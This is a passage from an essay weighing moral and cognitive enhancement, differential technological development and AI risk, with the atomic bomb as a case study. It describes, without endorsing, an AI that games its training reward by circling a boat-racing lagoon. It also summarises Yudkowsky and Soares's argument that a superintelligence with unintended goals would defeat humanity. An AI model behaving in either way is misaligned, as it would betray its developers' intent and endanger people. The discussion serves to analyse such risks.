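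Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) are antidepressants that make more serotonin available in the brain. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What moral virtues should we enhance* (2011) describes an experiment in which people who had taken an SSRI were less willing to approve of pushing a very large man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five workers. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one thinks pushing him would be right. A stronger aversion to pushing someone by hand also might do little to prevent a missile launch, because the two acts are not much alike.

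In a later experiment, in 2015, Molly Crockett and colleagues used real pain. They had 89 people take either the SSRI citalopram or a placebo, then choose between money and mild electric shocks, which would go either to themselves or to a stranger. People on the placebo gave up about 44 pence to spare a stranger one shock and about 35 pence to spare themselves one. Those on citalopram gave up about 73 pence for a stranger and 60 pence for themselves. People therefore valued a stranger's pain at roughly 1.3 times their own on the placebo and 1.2 times on the drug. Citalopram seems to have made people more averse to pain in general, without making them care more about others compared with themselves.

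Carter and Gordon also list propranolol, a heart drug, among the candidates. In 2012 Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues gave 36 white volunteers either a single dose of it or a placebo. Propranolol removed racial bias on a reaction-time test but did not change the attitudes the volunteers reported. Reaction times are a poor guide to how people treat others, and a single dose cannot show whether an effect lasts.

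Sparrow doubts that changes like these would count as moral enhancement. Sedative gas can stop an assault without making the attacker a better person, and a few glasses of beer can make people feel love for others. He is right that better feelings are not the same as better morals. Persson and Savulescu could reply that they would be satisfied with fewer massacres, even if the change didn't count as moral enhancement. But no drug has been shown to prevent massacres either.

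Persson and Savulescu's clearest example of a drug that changes behaviour is hormonal castration, which lowers the sex drive of men who might abuse children. They say no cognitive enhancement works as well. The treatment shows that drugs can make some people less dangerous. But doctors give it to men whose dangerous desire is already known, and nobody knows in advance which few people in a million would release a virus.

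Testing whether a drug worked on such people would also be very hard. Suppose one person in 100,000 is dangerous. Even if researchers could recognise every dangerous person after treatment, they would have to treat about 300,000 people and find none before they could be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen below one in 100,000. That is more than 400 times the number of people in the large oxytocin study.

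## The view that it depends on who or what becomes more intelligent first

Persson and Savulescu want morals to improve before intelligence does, or at least alongside it. People who hold the fourth view also care about order, but they want protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, and many of them want humans to become more intelligent before machines do. They think the value of more intelligence, like that of more money, depends on who gets it and what they use it for.

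Suppose that scientists will eventually discover both an easy way to make a deadly virus and a way to produce a vaccine against any virus within a week. If the vaccine method comes first, the virus is much less of a threat. If it comes *g* years later, and somebody would release a virus with a probability of *h* in each unprotected year, then

risk = 1 − (1 − h)ᵍ

If the yearly chance is 1 percent and the gap is twenty years, the total risk is 18 percent. The risk would fall to 9.6 percent if the vaccine method were discovered ten years sooner or the virus method ten years later, but it would stay at 18 percent if both were discovered ten years sooner. People would end up with the same knowledge in every case.

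### Giving up the most dangerous technologies

Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted people never to develop some technologies. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) most feared genetic engineering, intelligent robots, and nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule. Unlike an atomic bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus or a self-copying machine could multiply. Building a bomb also takes rare materials and large facilities, while the newer technologies might require little more than knowledge, which people can copy freely. Joy called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

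Joy considered defences and rejected them. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous ones. Joy replied that nothing could stop it from attacking the living things it was supposed to protect. He thought that defences against the other technologies would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threats, and that escaping into space would leave most people behind. The only option he saw left was relinquishment, his term for limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

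Some of Joy's fears have not come true. He thought the breakthrough nanotechnology needed was quite likely within twenty years, but it has not come after twenty-six. He was also too quick to dismiss defences. A planet-wide swarm of defensive machines might well be worse than the threat it guards against, but simpler defences, such as air filters in schools, do not carry that risk.

Joy's best example of relinquishment is the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The reasoning was that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but then be easy to copy, so the United States would be safer if it did not do the difficult part. This is a good argument because it appeals to a country's self-interest. An international treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the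 largest biological weapons programme in history. Joy knew that compliance would be hard to check, and he expected it to be harder for technologies that also have commercial uses.

### Speeding up protection

Bostrom made a less drastic proposal in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He suggested speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development. He assumed that if research continued, people would eventually develop nearly every important technology that is possible. A permanent ban would then probably be hopeless, but a ten-year delay might be achievable and could be enough.

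In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk lasts as long as people remain in some condition, such as having thousands of warheads ready to launch. It builds up every year, so it is better to leave that condition sooner. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as building the first superintelligence, a mind much more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Waiting a decade before such a step adds little risk in itself and gives people time to prepare. So someone mainly afraid of nuclear war has a reason to hurry, while someone mainly afraid of AI has a reason to slow down. Bostrom thought that smarter humans would probably build superintelligence sooner but be better prepared for it.

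Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, calls his version of the idea d/acc. The "acc" means acceleration, and the "d" can mean defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that places that are easy to defend also tend to be freer. Switzerland, for example, can give most of its power to small provinces partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. He would like technology to give everyone a similar defensive advantage.

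Buterin divides defence into four areas. Against physical disaster, he wants communities that can get by without long supply chains, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from supply failures rather than the blasts. Against disease, he wants cleaner indoor air, early detection, and nasal-spray vaccines that people could make locally and give themselves within a month of an outbreak. The other two areas concern computers. Cyber-defence protects against people everyone would recognise as attackers, such as thieves emptying an account. Info-defence, as he calls it, helps where people disagree about who is in the wrong, as they often do about misinformation.

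Nielsen (2023) says in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin combines many ideas that people often think are in tension. That may be why both enthusiasts and worriers praised him. It may also have helped that the two sides were arguing about whether to build a superintelligence, and people can support cleaner air and better locks without deciding that. Buterin admits this and discusses superintelligence separately.

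### Nobody controls the order

The obvious objection is that no one controls the order in which people make discoveries. Thousands of companies, universities and armies decide what to work on, and they mostly choose what pays or what they fear a rival will get first. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), an early reply to Joy, calls his thoughts about relinquishment "unrealistic". Joy's own account of the atomic bomb supports the objection. Fear that Hitler would get a bomb had driven Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists at Los Alamos, but the work continued after Germany surrendered. Joy thinks the most likely reason was momentum, because the first test was so close.

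Buterin agrees that the pursuit of profit will not put things in the right order, but he points out that people have changed the order before. Solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led governments to pay for research and engineers to do it. The ozone layer is recovering because governments made a treaty. These are good examples, but in both cases people were fixing a problem that was already visible. With a weapon that could kill everyone, they would have to act before there was any visible damage.

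Speeding something up is also much easier than slowing it down. One rich donor can bring a vaccine forward, and Buterin's fund, Balvi, pays for work on air filtering, cheap tests and vaccines. But a dangerous method stays undiscovered only if everyone who could discover it holds back. In the example of the virus and the vaccine, delaying the virus by ten years reduces the risk as much as getting the vaccine ten years sooner, but a few people could speed up the vaccine, while delaying the virus would need something like a treaty.

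People also may not know which technologies are protective. Buterin concedes that some could aid either defense or attack, and that the same technology may do each at different times. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first, whether that is the company repairing the software or a thief. The d/acc approach also has to outlast its founders, because later engineers who didn't share the idea could build whatever the founders had avoided.

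### Whether a machine is like a cleverer person

The case for more intelligent people may not carry over to machines, because people who gain 30 IQ points keep roughly human motives. They still get hungry and tired, love particular people, and mind being despised. Most would find the death of everyone they know unbearable. These motives have not prevented wars, but they explain why Persson and Savulescu have to worry about a small minority of people.

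Machines do not come with such motives. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, described a program their colleagues had trained to play a boat-racing game. The program earned points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers expected this to lead it around the track. Instead it found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but it scored higher than human players who finished the race. Any human player would have known that this was not racing. The program was very good at getting what its training rewarded, which was slightly different from what the researchers wanted.

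Modern AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing and often behave much more like people than the boat did, which is a fair reason to expect some human-like motives. But a system can also learn to produce kind sentences without having whatever makes people kind, and it is hard to tell the difference from outside. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 431*, compares AI systems to strange creatures that some people would rather believe are a pile of clothes on a chair. He thinks the central challenge is to find out what these systems are like and make sure the world sees them as they are. Clark has a business interest in people finding AI impressive, since he co-founded the AI company Anthropic, but he is right that nobody can judge the risk without knowing what the systems are like.

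Machines also differ from people in ways that would matter even if their motives were good. A company can copy a machine a million times. The formula used earlier for a million people with dangerous knowledge assumed that they act independently, so one person's madness doesn't make another's more likely. A million copies would share the same flaws, and might all go wrong on the same day. A cleverer child, by contrast, takes about twenty years to grow up, which gives parents, teachers and friends time to get to know them.

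More intelligent humans might not be so familiar either. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that parents who use a controversial technology may be unusually reckless or overconfident and pass these traits on to their children, and that some of the children might become selfish or nihilistic if they were persecuted. He also compares raising IQ without wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. These are real worries, but police and psychologists have at least some experience with nihilistic geniuses.

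### Which people get the machines first

Even if machines did exactly what they were told, it would matter who controlled them. Buterin takes seriously both the danger that AI kills everyone and the danger that it lets a few people rule everyone permanently. A dictator with obedient robots would no longer need soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. If machines also watched everyone, opponents might have nowhere to hide and regroup.

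He ran nine small polls asking his followers whether they would rather one body had advanced AI ten years before everyone else, or everyone waited ten years. The possible bodies included a company, a government and an international organisation. Most respondents chose the delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. His followers are not typical of the world, but such consistent results are a problem for anyone who wants to control who becomes more intelligent first by giving one trusted organisation the lead.

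The alternative is to have many competing AIs, so that none becomes much more powerful than the rest. Whether this could last depends on how they grow. Buterin explained the problem to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, a 10 percent lead stays a 10 percent lead. But if an AI can use its abilities to improve itself, a larger one may grow at a faster rate. Suppose the percentage growth rate is proportional to size. By the time the follower has grown tenfold, a leader that began 10 percent ahead will be eleven times the follower's size. Nobody knows which kind of growth is realistic, but competition would be much safer with the slower kind.

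Buterin would prefer humans to merge with the machines. People would begin with tools that keep a human involved at each step, then connect computers to their brains, and perhaps eventually run their minds on computers. Otherwise, he argues, humans could no more stay in charge of a superintelligence than an eight-year-old could keep a clever adult as a slave. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, suspects that merging is a vain hope. In chess, for example, a human with a computer could for some years beat a computer alone, but the programs are now so strong that the human adds little. A faster connection to the brain would not help much if the brain were the slow part.

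In 2024 Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 percent, slightly less than the year before. One of his reasons was that progress had felt slower over the previous year, which would be harder to say now. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, considered what governments should do if superintelligence was coming soon. He discussed making people legally liable for harm, and then a "soft pause". As Bitcoinist describes it, the chips in the most powerful AI computers would need weekly signatures from several international bodies. In an emergency, these bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. That would give people some control over who or what becomes more intelligent first, but only if governments had agreed to it and manufacturers had built the chips in advance.

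### Stopping the machines and improving the people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that governments should halt the development of superintelligence everywhere. They say that engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI performs well, rather than writing goals into it, so its goals may be only loosely related to what the engineers rewarded. They compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar contained energy, only for humans to invent sweeteners that contain almost none. A superintelligence could likewise have goals that nobody intended and no use for people, who would be in its way. Because it would plan better than humans, they argue, it would defeat them, and nobody would get a second try.

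Each of these steps is plausible, but together they don't justify the certainty of the title. Engineers test a system, find problems and train it again, which evolution could not do. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that tests on a system too weak to take over cannot show what it will do when it is strong enough. That is a good reply, but it supports uncertainty more than certainty. In a 2022 survey that Buterin cites, machine learning researchers on average put the chance that AI would kill everyone at 5 to 10 percent.

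A halt would only give people more time, and they would have to use it well. As Benson-Tilsen understands him, Yudkowsky hopes that much more intelligent people would solve the alignment problem, which is how to build a powerful AI that reliably does what its makers intend. Someone can therefore want to ban superintelligence and also raise human intelligence as quickly as possible. The two positions fit together if solving the problem takes more ability than anyone has now, and if enhanced humans can be trusted more than the machines they would be learning to build.

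The opposite case is that machines could bring the benefits much sooner. Ng hopes for cheap doctors and tutors, and Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, expects far more. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and suggested it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He argued that a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and that more talent would produce more of them. He also acknowledged that intelligence doesn't remove every obstacle, since cells still take time to grow and patients have to take a drug for a while before anyone knows whether it works.

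If he is right, many people would die during a halt of several decades from diseases that the machines might have cured. Relying on smarter humans to find the cures instead would take at least a generation longer. Supporters of a halt admit that enforcing it would also require governments to inspect one another's computing centres, which could expose secrets and give authoritarian governments another means of control.

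### Whether more intelligent people would make AI safer

Benson-Tilsen thinks more intelligent people would reduce the danger from AI in several ways besides solving alignment, including by weakening the motive to build it. If millions of human geniuses were already curing cancer and making wonderful films, people would have less reason to risk building a machine that might do the same. This would probably persuade much of the public, but perhaps not the companies, since a firm that could replace its office staff with software would still want to.

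He also argues that leaders of AI research would act more safely if they were more intelligent, because even among them, most don't want everyone to die. Someone with a good feel for exponential growth can look at the first thousand cases in a pandemic and be afraid at the right time. Likewise, a clever enough researcher might feel the danger of AI as near and concrete. Other people would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from those who obviously understood AI better than they did.

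So far, intelligence has not produced much agreement about the risk from AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and LeCun thinks such fears are badly mistaken. A reader commenting on *HIA and X-risk part 2* similarly observed that millions of people have IQs above 145, and almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk. Benson-Tilsen replied that judgement about strategy may require rarer traits as well as intelligence, and that more intelligence would still help people with those traits.

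Benson-Tilsen says that many of the reasons for worry in that essay do not represent his actual beliefs. The most interesting reasons depend on a distinction between two kinds of AI research, which he calls Red and Blue. Red research greatly scales up ideas that already work. It needs money, electricity and buildings full of chips, so governments can find it and regulate it. Blue research looks for new ideas. Someone can do it with an ordinary computer and a few clever friends, and a government would struggle even to define what it was banning. Benson-Tilsen thinks Red research is more likely to set off a rapid takeoff in AI at any given time, but Blue research brings one closer in the long run.

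More intelligent people would speed up whatever depends most on difficult ideas. Suppose a share *b* of the time that a project takes goes on such ideas, and enhanced people have them *k* times as fast. Then

time needed = original time × (1 − b + b/k)

In the invented example below, each kind of work would have taken 20 years, and enhanced people have difficult ideas three times as fast.

| Kind of work | Share of time spent on difficult ideas | Years needed |
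|---|---|---|
| Blue research | 90% | 8.0 |
| Alignment | 70% | 10.7 |
| Red research | 30% | 16.0 |
| Regulation | 10% | 18.7 |

Regulation speeds up least because it mostly takes explaining, negotiating and waiting for busy politicians to pay attention. If the danger comes from Red research, enhancement helps, because the alignment researchers finish more than five years before the machine arrives instead of at the same time. If it comes from Blue research, the machine arrives nearly three years before they finish. But these results depend on a guess about how much of the time in alignment research goes to difficult ideas. If it is 95 percent, the alignment researchers finish in 7.3 years, before the machine arrives even if the danger comes from Blue research.

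Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to expect greater human intelligence to help alignment less than other AI research. Capability researchers can run many experiments at once and see immediately what works, and they can often combine one new technique with several old ones. In alignment, the worst problems may only appear in systems that are already dangerous. Researchers also have to understand each other's failures before they know where to look, so a hundred extra people may mostly repeat one another's work. Alignment may also take more patience and humility, which IQ tests don't measure. He infers that alignment would benefit from a few people of extraordinary ability, whereas capability research would also benefit from a large number of fairly clever people. The embryo selection that clinics now offer could at most produce the second group.

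### Whether human enhancement comes too late

Another commenter objects that machines will probably surpass human intelligence before people can enhance their own. He expects AI as capable as humans in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years after that, whereas human enhancement might take about 50 years. Benson-Tilsen replies that the technology for large genetic gains could be ready in 5 to 10 years if somebody spent roughly $200 million to $1 billion on it. If the technology took 10 years and the children then needed 25 to grow up, the first enhanced scientists would start work in about 35 years.

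The table gives the chance that nobody has built a superintelligence by then, if the chance of building one is the same every year.

| Yearly chance of superintelligence | Not yet built after 35 years | Not yet built after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 36% |
| 5% | 17% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

At a yearly chance of 5 percent, enhancement would probably come too late, but getting it in 35 years instead of 50 would still raise the chance of having it in time by about 9 percentage points. If enhanced people could save the world, that gain would be well worth a billion dollars. At 10 percent a year, the same effort gains only 2 points. A treaty that reduced the yearly chance from 5 percent to 2 percent would do more than getting enhancement sooner, raising the chance of having enhanced scientists in time from 17 to 49 percent. People who want to enhance humans first therefore need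 a halt, or at least a slowdown, more than they need better genetics.

Enhancement also has a drawback if it does come in time. If nobody has built a superintelligence after 35 years, the most likely reasons are that governments stopped companies from scaling up the existing methods, or that scaling was not enough. In either case, the remaining work would be mostly Blue research, which enhanced people would speed up most and governments could regulate least. The enhanced scientists would therefore arrive when their intelligence was both most useful and most dangerous.

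Fear of human enhancement could speed up the AI race decades before any enhanced person was old enough to help. Benson-Tilsen suggests that AI researchers might hurry if they expected more intelligent people to replace them or shut them down. A government might do the same if a rival were enhancing its population and keeping the technology to itself.

### What happened in 2026

Human enhancement remains mostly a plan, but AI companies have begun to report that their models have abilities that could help people make weapons. The best experiment on novices was reassuring, but it used older models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants attempted laboratory tasks like those someone would need to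 master to produce a virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out that AI doubled or halved the chance of success. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

In its June 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The finding fits the trial fairly well, since a group with money and trained staff could make better use of expert advice than someone with no laboratory experience.

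Computer attacks require no laboratory work. On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level of cyber ability it calls Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model at roughly that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had first treated a model as High, the level below, only seven months earlier. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Restricting access this way is differential development on a small scale, if the people who get the model first use it to repair software. It works only until another developer releases an equally capable model to everyone.

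Anthropic and OpenAI assessed their own products, and a company can gain from making its product sound either powerful or safe. But both companies accepted restrictions that lost them customers, which makes their findings more credible.

AI companies have also started to talk about slowing down. A letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, which it could do alone. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed about the pace and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although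 ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that his company had held back a model.

Dario Amodei, who wrote *Machines of Loving Grace*, now wants to go more slowly, which weakens the idea that only people who undervalue the benefits favour delay. But the companies made only the commitment that does not require any of them to slow down. To slow down, each would need to trust the others to do the same, or a government would have to force them all.

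Governments have been more reluctant. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, the United States announced that it and China would open a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next due by November.

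## Whether added intelligence produces weapons faster than safeguards: the atomic bomb as a test

People who want safeguards to come before weapons need to know how quickly added intelligence would produce each. The atomic bomb is a good test case because historians know who had which idea and when, and because people have spent more than eighty years trying to control it. More intelligence would have sped up work on the bomb and its safeguards only where thinking was the bottleneck.

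### What held the bomb up

On 12 September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writes that this annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron hits a nucleus and releases two more neutrons, and each of those hits another nucleus, the reaction doubles at every step. About eighty doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second.

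Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction only a year and a half after James Chadwick discovered the neutron, but he did not know which element would work. He wanted to test them all but could not raise the money. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that the patent no longer seemed necessary. That same month Hahn and Strassmann found the barium that revealed nuclear fission.

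Scientists could have discovered fission four years sooner. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and probably split it, but they thought they had made new elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack published a paper that year pointing out that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Hardly anyone took her seriously, and she did not do the experiment herself. The delay seems fortunate, since a discovery in 1934 would have given Nazi Germany five years to work on fission before the war.

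The next difficult idea came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, in March 1940. Physicists had mostly calculated how much natural uranium a bomb would need, and their answers came out in tons. Frisch and Peierls did the calculation for pure uranium-235, the form that splits most easily and makes up less than 1 percent of the natural metal, and got about a pound. This was far too low, but they were right that a bomb could fit in an aircraft, and their short memorandum persuaded the British government to look into it. They also noted that nobody could use such a bomb without killing large numbers of civilians.

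From then on, industrial production was the main limit. According to Rovelli's *The responsibility of scientists* (2026), the Manhattan Project directly employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $2 billion, or around $37 billion today. More than four fifths of the money went to the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and only about 4 percent to Los Alamos. Physicists there finished designing the uranium bomb months before the plants had produced enough uranium for one. Niels Bohr had said in 1939 that nobody could make a bomb without turning the whole country into a factory, and after seeing the project he told colleagues that they had done just that.

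Germany had excellent physicists too, including Werner Heisenberg, but Rovelli notes that it had nothing comparable to the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the German authorities concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war and kept their programme small.

### How much sooner a cleverer population would have had it

The first test took place in July 1945, six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Suppose that a third of that time was spent on difficult ideas, and that more intelligent people would have had those ideas three times as fast. They would have saved about a year and a half and tested a bomb in early 1944. If they had also noticed fission in 1934, they could have gained up to four more years, though perhaps fewer, because the war persuaded governments to pay for the factories. A reasonable guess is that they would have had the bomb one to six years sooner.

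This guess assumes that people became more intelligent in the early 1930s. If humans had been much more intelligent for centuries, they would presumably have developed Newton's physics and everything built on it sooner, and the bomb might have come generations earlier. Similarly, if people became more intelligent now, they would at first mostly finish projects that others had begun, but in the long run they would also start projects that nobody has thought of yet.

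Ideas mattered more for the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller had been working on one since 1942 but had no workable design until 1951, when he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a new approach. Twenty months later, the United States tested a device nearly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Oppenheimer had opposed the project in 1949, partly on moral grounds, but he later called the new design "technically sweet" and said that when people see something like that, they go ahead and do it. A few more people of Ulam's ability might have produced the hydrogen bomb several years earlier.

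Building an atomic bomb took less and less talent after the first one had gone off. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and Bostrom says it would have succeeded within another year or two even without its spies. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. In less than three years they produced a design that experts thought would work. But they had no uranium or plutonium, and getting it would have been the hard part.

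### What people thought of to stop it

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project only because he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after hearing that Germany had given up on building one. His departure did not slow the work, because the project had plenty of other physicists. But he spent much of the next fifty years bringing Soviet and Western scientists together to discuss disarmament, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize for it in 1995.

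Very intelligent people gave the government opposite advice about using the atomic bomb. In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago under James Franck advised against a surprise attack on Japan. They thought the United States could keep its lead for only a few years, and that using the bomb without warning would make it much harder to agree on controls afterwards. They suggested demonstrating it in an uninhabited place. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Truman probably never saw it. But a panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

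Franck's committee was right about the arms race. The following year, Oppenheimer and others took about two months to draw up a plan for an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and plants. The United States presented a stricter version to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The main ideas for controlling the bomb were ready within a year of Hiroshima and had taken far less thought than the bomb itself, which is some evidence against Benson-Tilsen's claim that good outcomes need more ideas than harm does. The governments did not trust each other enough to carry them out.

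Agreement on limiting nuclear tests took much longer. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground, after researchers had found radioactive strontium from the tests in children's teeth. They left out underground tests partly because instruments could not reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake, so better seismology might have led to a wider ban. Countries agreed on a complete ban in 1996, when the instruments were much better, but it has not taken effect because some of the required governments have not ratified it.

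The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has probably done more. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and to accept inspections, and countries with them promised to work towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries would have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it now. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. American alliances also helped, because countries under American protection had less need of their own weapons.

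Some safeguards were inventions. From 1962 the United States fitted many of its weapons with electronic locks, so that a rogue officer or a thief could not set them off without a code. Satellites let each superpower count the other's missile silos, so they could check compliance with a treaty without letting foreign inspectors in. But people can make such safeguards useless. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

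The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today. Rovelli credits the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties with a cut of 80 percent, and says Mikhail Gorbachev acknowledged that scientists had made him more aware of the danger. The treaties account for only part of the decline, since both sides also retired thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty when the Cold War ended. Scientists could supply the warnings and the means of verification, but they had to wait for a Soviet leader who would listen.

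It took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a bomb, and another eighteen to get from the bomb to a partial test ban. If everyone had been more intelligent by the same proportion, the bomb would probably have been sped up more than the treaties, because building it depended more on thinking. This would not hold if more intelligent leaders had also been quicker to trust each other or to see that they had to.

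### Two close calls, and 2026

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosives to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain thought war had begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of using it. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing.

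On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more, and saw that radar had not confirmed the warning. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, but he was the one who had to judge it within minutes.

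Petrov is a good example of intelligence as a safeguard, because he worked out that the warning system was wrong. Other intelligent people had designed the system and left very little time for anyone to correct its mistakes. Arkhipov and Petrov also show how much depended on who was on duty. An electronic lock works no matter who is on shift, but neither country had a device that could do what these two men did.

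Since then governments have let much of the treaty system lapse. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and China has been enlarging its arsenal. Rovelli, a theoretical physicist, wrote his July essay to call on scientists to speak up again. He reports that 30 Nobel laureates, AI leaders and representatives of universities and research institutions signed a declaration for disarmament on 16 July. In 2021, more than 50 laureates signed an appeal for every country to cut its military spending by 2 percent.

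Rovelli blames war on a "lack of rationality" and thinks that reasonable people would find reasonable solutions. If so, humanity needs more reason, and its intelligence was never the problem. But two reasonable governments can each arm because neither can be sure of the other, even when both see that they would be safer if neither armed. Rovelli also calls it childish to think that Russia could threaten London, Paris or Berlin, since it has not managed to take Kyiv. He does not discuss Poland and the Baltic states, which have more reason to worry. He is more convincing when he says that the leaders of the 1960s to 1980s made agreements while regarding each other as enemies, so today's leaders do not have to be friends first.

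### If anyone could make one

So far, anyone who wants a bomb has had to get hold of uranium or plutonium. This has helped every other safeguard to work, because inspectors only have to watch a few hundred large plants. But enrichment happens to be difficult, and nobody made it so as a safeguard. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had discovered that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass were enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Inspectors could not have watched every home where someone might build such a bomb.

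In Bostrom's story, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but he cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. He gets Einstein to help him warn President Roosevelt, as he did in reality. The government bans nuclear physics, and some of the physicists who lose their jobs work out the reason. The secret also gets out through spies and scientists abroad. After a few cities are destroyed, governments try to confiscate all glass and batteries, using spies in every street and summary executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the other, civilisation breaks down, and whoever rebuilds it faces the same problem once they can make glass and batteries again.

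Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some, such as the atomic bomb, have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone abhors, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy everything. By devastation he means that at least 15 percent of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

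Bostrom does not claim to have proved the hypothesis, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also warns that if a weapon gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first, even cautious leaders may feel they have to use it. Nuclear missiles came close to creating this pressure whenever one side feared it could lose its own before firing them.

One could escape such a world by changing any of the three conditions. Bostrom's most thorough remedy is constant surveillance of everyone, perhaps in place before the dangerous technology arrives, though he admits that this has its own dangers. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These are more like the controls on uranium because they also rely on a bottleneck, though an artificial one.

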